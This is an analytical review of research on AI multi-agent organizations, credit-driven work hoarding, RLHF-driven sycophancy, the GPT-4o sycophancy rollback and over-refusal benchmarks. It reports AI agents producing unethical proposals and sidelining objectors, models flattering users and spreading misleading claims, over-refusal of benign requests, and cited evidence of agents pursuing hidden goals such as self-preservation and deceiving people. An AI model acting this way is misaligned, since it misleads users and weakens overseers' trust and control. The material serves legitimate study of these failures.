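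Waites reports on 474 tasks. The Corroborator classified 52 percent of the documents it reviewed as fabricated. The system completed 69 percent of its projects, and the successful ones took 4.3 rounds of drafting and review on average. One assignment required a survey of research literature but supplied only raw transcripts of searches, so it was impossible to complete honestly. Over five rounds, the system moved from trying to invent the survey to refusing and proposing alternatives, although nobody had instructed it to.

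These figures show that a composition can keep working under reviewers who reject about half of what they see. Waites gave it no faster route, so we can't tell whether it would choose such reviewers. He also had no comparison group without reviewers, used a single family of language models, and relied on one of those models to decide what was fabricated. The system drafted the paper about itself, under his direction, which is another reason to want an independent test.

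### Objections inside AI organizations

The other study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared teams of AI agents with a single agent doing the same job. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, set twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics.

Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy, modelled on conduct that US regulators had alleged was unlawful. The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern. They emailed one another over several rounds, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and was told to simulate a discussion among them. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided the work of writing a program among coding agents, which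 had to approve each other's work. One program recommended news articles, in a setting where false articles drew more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

In one example from Shen and colleagues, a bank asked for 25 percent more profit from consumer loans. The bank mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poor households and members of minorities who kept extending their loans. A single AI agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer products instead. A language model graded its response 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. An organization of agents proposed finding such customers by the income of their neighbourhood and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. Its response scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for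 business value.

The table shows how far an organization's average ethics score fell below a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the software tasks, the score measured how little misinformation the program recommended or how few sepsis cases it missed.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

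With the older model, organizations did better on business goals and worse on ethics in all three settings. Single agents' refusals earn a perfect ethics score, but they explain only about a fifth of the difference in the consultancy. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found those from organizations less ethical. With the newer model, the difference almost vanished except in news recommendation. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-Mini often failed to send emails in the right format. The result therefore holds for some models and tasks, but not for AI organizations in general.

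The researchers identified two causes from transcripts of the agents' work. The first was task decomposition. An agent that prepared financial projections received only that part of the problem and tended to neglect any concern its instructions didn't mention. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, whereas 37 of 50 teams used a language model with no explicit safeguard.

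The second cause was failed coordination. Some consultancy agents raised ethical objections by email. Colleagues busy with their own sub-tasks ignored these agents and later left them off their emails. In one software run, an agent wrote a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked the agent in charge of the ranking engine to approve it. The second agent had already built a more balanced algorithm, but it approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict.

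The needs of the task explain the consultancy's emails more simply than a wish to escape interference, such as an agency might have. An agent that has to finish a proposal needs colleagues who send figures and has no use for one that declines to take part. The proposal still suffers as much as it would if someone had wanted the objectors out of the way. The approval in the software team is the opposite of guarding turf, since an official who guarded the ranking engine would be unlikely to let a colleague override it without objecting.

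Simple forms of extra review did not close the gap. Counting review as part of success can therefore keep a reviewer in the process without making the reviewer check the work carefully. Shen and colleagues studied only agents that cooperated towards a shared goal, so the study can't show whether the agents would have fought over tasks.

### Keeping work that a specialist does better

Credit for individual services changes the incentives. Take a general contract service that receives 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. It succeeds on 95 percent of the easy tasks and 50 percent of the hard ones, while a specialist service would succeed on 90 percent of the hard ones. If the general service keeps everything, it earns credit for:

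0.95 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 57 + 20 = 77

If it refers the hard tasks, it earns credit for only 57, but the whole system completes:

57 + 0.9 × 40 = 57 + 36 = 93

If the city decides which services to retain by how many completed contracts each is credited with, it will keep those that hoard work and drop those that refer it to others. It then loses 16 completed contracts in every 100, even though each decision to retain a service appears to reward productivity.

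This can happen quickly. Suppose hoarding services handle a tenth of the city's work at first, and the city divides each week's work in proportion to the credit each type of service earned the week before. The ratio of hoarders' work to everyone else's then grows by a factor of 77/57, or about 1.35, every week. After eight weeks the hoarders handle 55 percent of the work. Selection requires lasting differences in traits and enough closures to change the mix. AI services can meet these conditions more easily than agencies, because a copy keeps the traits of the original and a city can drop a service in an afternoon.

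The result depends on what the city counts:

| What the service is scored on | If it keeps all 100 tasks | If it refers the 40 hard ones | Favoured choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own completed tasks | 77 | 57 | Keep |
| Its success rate | 77% | 95% | Refer |
| Tasks the whole system completes | 77 | 93 | Refer |

Selecting on success rate leads to the right choice here, but for the wrong reason. It would also lead the service to refer the hard tasks to a specialist that completed only 40 percent of them, leaving the system with 57 + 16 = 73 completed contracts instead of 77. A service selected this way would resemble the FBI under Hoover, which preferred cases it could solve and stayed away from narcotics.

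The city could also give the general service a share *c* of the credit for the specialist's successes. The general service then scores higher by referring the hard tasks if 57 + 36*c* is more than 77, so *c* has to exceed about 56 percent. Scoring the whole system avoids this calculation, but with dozens of services it is hard to tell which ones improved the total.

Like the argument about approvals, this is an inference. It is consistent with the "Turf Wars" experiment, in which people with no careers or mission at stake guarded a project when the credit was large enough. But those people could see the payoffs and respond to them, while a fixed service behaves the same way until someone retrains or replaces it. The owner of a whole composition also has good reason to notice the difference between 77 and 93. Hoarding is more likely where several companies supply the services, each charges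 for completed tasks, and nobody measures the total.

### Delegation without turf

Neither the AI organizations study nor recent work on how AI agents delegate and compete reports hoarding of this kind, so turf-guarding among AI services is still a prediction.

One line of work gives agents the opposite incentive, to hand work over. In the delegation game of *History Matters* (2026), three agents of different ability earn a reward for the result, and each pays its own costs, such as the fee for using its language model. Handing over a task costs an agent less than doing it. Weaker agents also do simple tasks more cheaply, so stronger agents have reason to pass these on. Such a rule might lead to too much delegation, because an agent saves its own costs even when the work costs another agent more.

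An AI agent may also keep work for reasons unrelated to credit. Some systems let agents bid for a task by estimating how well they would do it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that language models often overestimate their abilities. A general service that puts its chances on hard contracts at 95 percent, when they are really 50, will outbid a specialist that correctly estimates its own at 90. The guide recommends that bids take account of past success on similar tasks. This would correct the overconfidence, but it would also make a service's future work depend on its record, much as an official's career depends on past performance.

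Ignorance of other agents has a similar effect. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how a task can stall because an agent doesn't realize that another agent has the tool it needs, and how agents with a poor understanding of one another may duplicate work. Delegating also takes skill. *SearchSwarm* (2026) points out that an agent has to judge when to hand over a task, define the part it hands over, supply the necessary background and fit the result into the rest. An agent that delegates badly may get better results by doing the work itself.

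These causes are hard to tell apart by observation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that when agents learn to delegate through trial and error, the resulting pattern is opaque, and that such systems lack ways to enforce accountability. To separate the causes, researchers could train one group of services on the tasks they complete themselves and another on the tasks the whole system completes, then give both groups the same contracts. If both kept the same number of hard contracts, the likely cause would be overconfidence, ignorance or poor delegation. If the first group kept more, the likely cause would be credit.

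Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, recommend studying such systems with the economics of employers and employees. A supervising agent that hands out sub-tasks doesn't see everything its subordinates see, just as Niskanen's sponsor doesn't know the bureau's costs. They point out that this does no harm if the subordinates report truthfully and have the same incentives as the supervisor. But they cite evidence that agents built on language models sometimes pursue hidden goals, such as self-preservation, and deceive people or other agents. This evidence makes it more plausible that agents would defend turf, but a hidden goal need not involve keeping a task from a competitor.

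### Motives copied from people

AI services could also imitate people's concern for their careers and pride, because language models learn from huge amounts of text about people who want power, resources and a secure future. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel". He thinks the patterns models learn this way are easier to change than an animal's drives, because they appear in some contexts and not in others. A service instructed to act as head of the contracts department may therefore write as such a person would, and object when a hard contract goes to someone else.

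The nearest evidence comes from an experiment on rivalry over answers rather than tasks. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had groups of four or ten language models discuss a question over several rounds. In some debates, they told the models that only one could win and that the loser "will be removed from the platform". Another language model rated how often the participants exaggerated their own contributions, attacked others, flattered or used inflammatory language.

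In groups of four, the average score for this behaviour rose from 0.27 to 1.18 when the models wrote short persuasive essays, and from 0.07 to 0.19 when they looked for factual answers. A measure of factual accuracy in the essays also fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and the share of correct answers to the factual questions fell from 24 to 20 percent. A fair judge who commented on the quality of the proposals after each round lowered the essay score for this behaviour to 0.71. But the judge also halved the share of correct answers to the factual questions, to 10 percent, perhaps by discouraging guesses.

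Without the threat, the models showed almost none of this behaviour. Ma and colleagues therefore show that a few sentences can produce rivalry among models that have no careers, but they do not show that it arises by itself. The models may have been imitating people who fear for their jobs. They may also have been following instructions, since the prompt told them they could win only if the evaluator adopted their proposal.

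A model that guards work because it is imitating an official should respond to different changes than one that does so because it was selected for earning credit. If it is imitating an official, it should give up hard contracts more readily when its instructions call it "step three" than when they call it a department head, even if the scoring stays the same. Changing the scoring should have little effect until somebody uses the new scores to retrain or replace the model. If past selection for credit is the cause, a new job title should make little difference.

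## Approval-seeking in AI compared with agency reputation

Developers train language models partly on people's opinions of the models' answers, so a model can learn to please people even when it should not. The most common form of this, called sycophancy, is agreeing with or flattering a user who needs correcting. Agencies also try to please their audiences, but they do so to protect a reputation that can last for decades.

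### How feedback training works

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. People compare answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict those choices.
3. The developer adjusts the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, without moving too far from how it answered before.

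In the most common version of the second step, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference d between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cured his flu last winter and asks whether to take them again. Antibiotics don't work against flu, but agreeing with him may seem kinder than correcting him. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time, its score must be higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. In an idealized version of the third step, each unit of training pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that agreed 30 percent of the time before training would agree 39 percent of the time at a pressure of 1, and 76 percent at a pressure of 5.

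If raters preferred the correction by the same margin, a pressure of 5 would instead reduce agreement to 5 percent. Training therefore amplifies the raters' existing preference. The agreeing answer can still score lower when it wins most comparisons, because lopsided comparisons count for more. If it wins 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, its average score is slightly lower than the correction's.

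Raters may approve of an inaccurate answer because they find agreement more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training on human feedback could make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

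Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with an error. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and had a model write 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers generated more answers to each of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common, while on the other questions it became less common. Feedback training can therefore reduce sycophancy on most questions and still increase it on a large minority.

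### Raters, rubrics and warmth

Raters show only a modest preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human choices between answers. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims, where a model ought to agree.

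The collections differed most on false moral and interpersonal claims. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, voters favored agreement by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which focused more on differences in values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement most when they rate answers to questions they wrote themselves. But the collections also differ in their questions, raters and instructions, so the comparison doesn't establish that rating answers to one's own questions caused the gap.

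Developers can also replace human raters with an AI judge that follows a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for qualities such as supportiveness, whose rubric penalized answers that challenged the user's position. They trained a small model on rubrics for 20 such qualities, and on opposite rubrics for comparison. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the original rubrics and 36.9 percent with the opposite ones. The effect is small, especially since they had picked the 20 qualities for their likely link with sycophancy. Among randomly chosen qualities, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

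Training a model's tone can affect its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were also 40 percent more likely to validate users' false beliefs, according to the researchers' summary for Oxford University (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026). PsyPost reports that models trained to be cold stayed as accurate as the originals, so retraining alone did not cause the errors.

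### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

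The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release. It trusted the users' ratings and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

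This is the best-documented case of user approval misleading an AI developer, although the account is OpenAI's own. OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

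Less extreme flattery can last longer because people like it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on requests for personal advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In one example, retold by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

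Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. The experiment had no neutral model, so people's dislike of criticism may explain some of the difference. It also measured what people intended to do, and some who planned to return to the model might have changed their minds after trying and failing to repair the relationship.

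### Training a model to win

Competition for customers or votes can have a similar effect without anyone asking for agreement. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, campaign for politicians and write social media posts about the news. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or event. GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

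The table gives results for that second version. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50 percent. The last two columns show how many messages another AI model judged to misrepresent the product or contain disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
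| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. Most of these increases are small in absolute terms. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou's summary pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes from Llama with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation from Qwen, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was.

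Two rows don't fit the idea that the models won approval by misleading people. In sales, Qwen became more misleading but won hardly any more customers. On social media, Llama won more often and became more truthful. Human buyers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but this doesn't show that false claims persuaded them.

The simulated customers saw only the two pitches. They never received the watch case, found out what it was made of, or met the seller again. A regulator that misleads the public takes a greater risk, because its audiences may discover the truth and remember it.

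### Which features of reputation a model has

The table compares agencies, models and developers on three features of a concern for reputation.

| Feature | Agency | Trained model | Its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiences remember its past conduct | Yes | Within a conversation, and later in some products | Yes |
| It adapts to what an audience believes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It gives up approval now for better standing later | Sometimes | No good evidence | Sometimes |

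The second feature has the best support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a message designed to invite inappropriate agreement. The profile increased such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 percent from those who seemed open to it. The models therefore respond to the particular person, but they could do so without any plan to win that person's approval.

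Models can also adapt to each person more freely than agencies can. An agency with conflicting audiences has reason to be vague, because opposite promises are likely to be discovered, as they would be if a bank supervisor made them to customers and banks. A model that pleases users one at a time can give them definite but contradictory answers. For example, a chatbot can support both sides of a divorce in separate conversations, and neither spouse may ever find out.

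An AI model's memory is more limited than an agency's. During a conversation, the user and the model can both refer to the model's earlier statements. Afterwards the user still remembers them, but the model has no record unless the product stores one. Ratings may also influence the next version, as the thumbs ratings did at OpenAI, much as a city might keep the contract services that earn the most credit. This can happen even if the old version has no information or preferences about its successor.

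Nor does training on single answers give a model any reason to sacrifice approval now. Suppose the user with flu gives an agreeing answer 8 out of 10. He later learns that the antibiotics were useless and gives the model 5 in each of its next four conversations with him. A correction earns only 6 at first but 8 in each later conversation:

Agree: 8 + 4 × 5 = 28

Correct: 6 + 4 × 8 = 38

A developer who trains a model on the total rather than the first rating will favour correction over agreement. That model would give up approval now for a better reputation later, as an agency does, but it might only have learned that corrections score well.

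Flattery is also more rewarding because users don't seem to allow for it when they judge an AI model's answers. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often described sycophantic AI models as objective, fair or honest. By contrast, employers in Holmström's model of careers subtract the effort they expect from an official before they judge her talent.

### Refusals and regulators' caution

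A model trained only to please users would seldom refuse them, yet some models refuse harmless requests. Safety training is a likely cause. If training penalizes a harmful answer nine times as heavily as a needless refusal, the threshold rule from drug approval implies that the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds 10 percent. The developer may choose such a penalty because a chatbot's help with a crime is more likely to make the news than a needless refusal.

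Needless refusals are still more visible than delayed drugs, because a biologist knows that a chatbot has refused to answer and can ask another one. Researchers can also send harmless requests to many models and count the refusals:

- *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92 percent of the time on prompts classed as benign. Across all the prompts, including riskier ones, it refused 97 percent of the time and Mistral Large 3 less than 1 percent.
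- *AOR-Bench* (2026) used audio requests that seem harmful but are not. Three versions of Gemini refused between 48 and 56 percent of them on average.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose difficult prompts. The biology result for benign prompts also rests on only 12 prompts, each tried five times. Refusal rates depend on both the wording and the kind of answer requested. In *RefusalBench*, one change of framing raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from less than 1 percent to 87 percent. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the refusal disappeared in 263 cases.

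The refusals in the biology figures resemble the behavior of a regulator that fears blame for a bad approval. But a developer who cared only about preventing a biological attack might accept the same refusals, just as a regulator who cared only about patients might be slow to approve a risky drug. Jordan counts requests that a developer's filter blocks separately from those the model itself refuses, and only the model's own refusals are evidence about the model.

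A model's tendency to please people also seems partly separate from its tendency to refuse their requests. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm made more errors, but according to PsyPost they refused harmful requests as often as before.

### The developer's own reputation

Unlike GPT-4o, OpenAI has employees with careers and has a reputation among users, investors and legislators. Its response to the sycophancy episode resembles how the agencies in earlier sections behaved. It withdrew a version that its test users had liked, published two explanations and admitted that launching the update had been "the wrong call". OpenAI gave up some immediate approval, perhaps to protect its future reputation, though concern for vulnerable users would explain the same decisions.

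OpenAI's interests differed from the behaviour it had trained into the model. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's published rules for its models include a section against sycophancy. He was concerned that it had released a model whose goals were so different from the ones it wanted. If we treated the model and the company as one actor, we would have to say that it sought approval first by flattering users and then by apologizing for the flattery.

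A developer's reputation can restrain flattery only if people notice the flattery. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it brings users back. The GPT-4o withdrawal shows that public embarrassment can outweigh this incentive, but users may never complain about a model that takes their side a little too often. Developers who respond mainly to complaints could therefore remove obvious flattery and leave subtle flattery in place.

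OpenAI also has to satisfy many audiences with one product. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. It promised users more control over the model's behaviour. More control would reduce the conflict between audiences, but it might also let people who want flattery ask for it.

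### An experiment to separate habit from reputation

Some results suggest that sycophancy is a habit triggered by wording. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' answers shifted when users leaned towards or against the same claim. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the shift only moderately and sometimes increased it. Asking them to consider what they would say if the user had assumed the opposite reduced it almost to zero. A model deliberately seeking the user's approval would still have had a reason to agree after considering the opposite view. But these tests did not vary whether anyone would remember the answer, so they can't rule out a concern for reputation.

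A better experiment would give a model questions from users who hold false beliefs and would initially be pleased if it agreed with them. The researchers would vary what happens later: some users never learn the truth, some learn it and remember which AI service advised them, and some learn it but have no way to tell which service did.

| What drives the model's answers | User never learns the truth | User learns it and remembers the service | User learns it but can't identify the service |
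|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of pleasing | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Concern for a lasting reputation | Agrees | Corrects | Agrees |
| Concern for accuracy | Corrects | Corrects | Corrects |

The third group is necessary because merely mentioning that the truth will come out could remind a model to be accurate. If the model corrects the second group much more often than the third, the difference must come from being remembered. Researchers should choose models that don't agree with everyone in every situation. *SyPS* (2026) provides a score that can identify them by separating steady sycophancy from sycophancy that changes with social cues.

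Even a clear difference could be imitation, since models have read many stories about people who behave better when others will remember it. The researchers could therefore avoid describing the users' memory in words. During training, they could mark returning users with one arbitrary symbol and one-time users with another, and score the model on its ratings over several conversations. Then they could swap the symbols' meanings and show the model a few examples in which users with the other symbol return. A model that had only learned to correct users with a particular symbol would keep doing so until further training, while one that was protecting its reputation should start correcting the users who now remember it.
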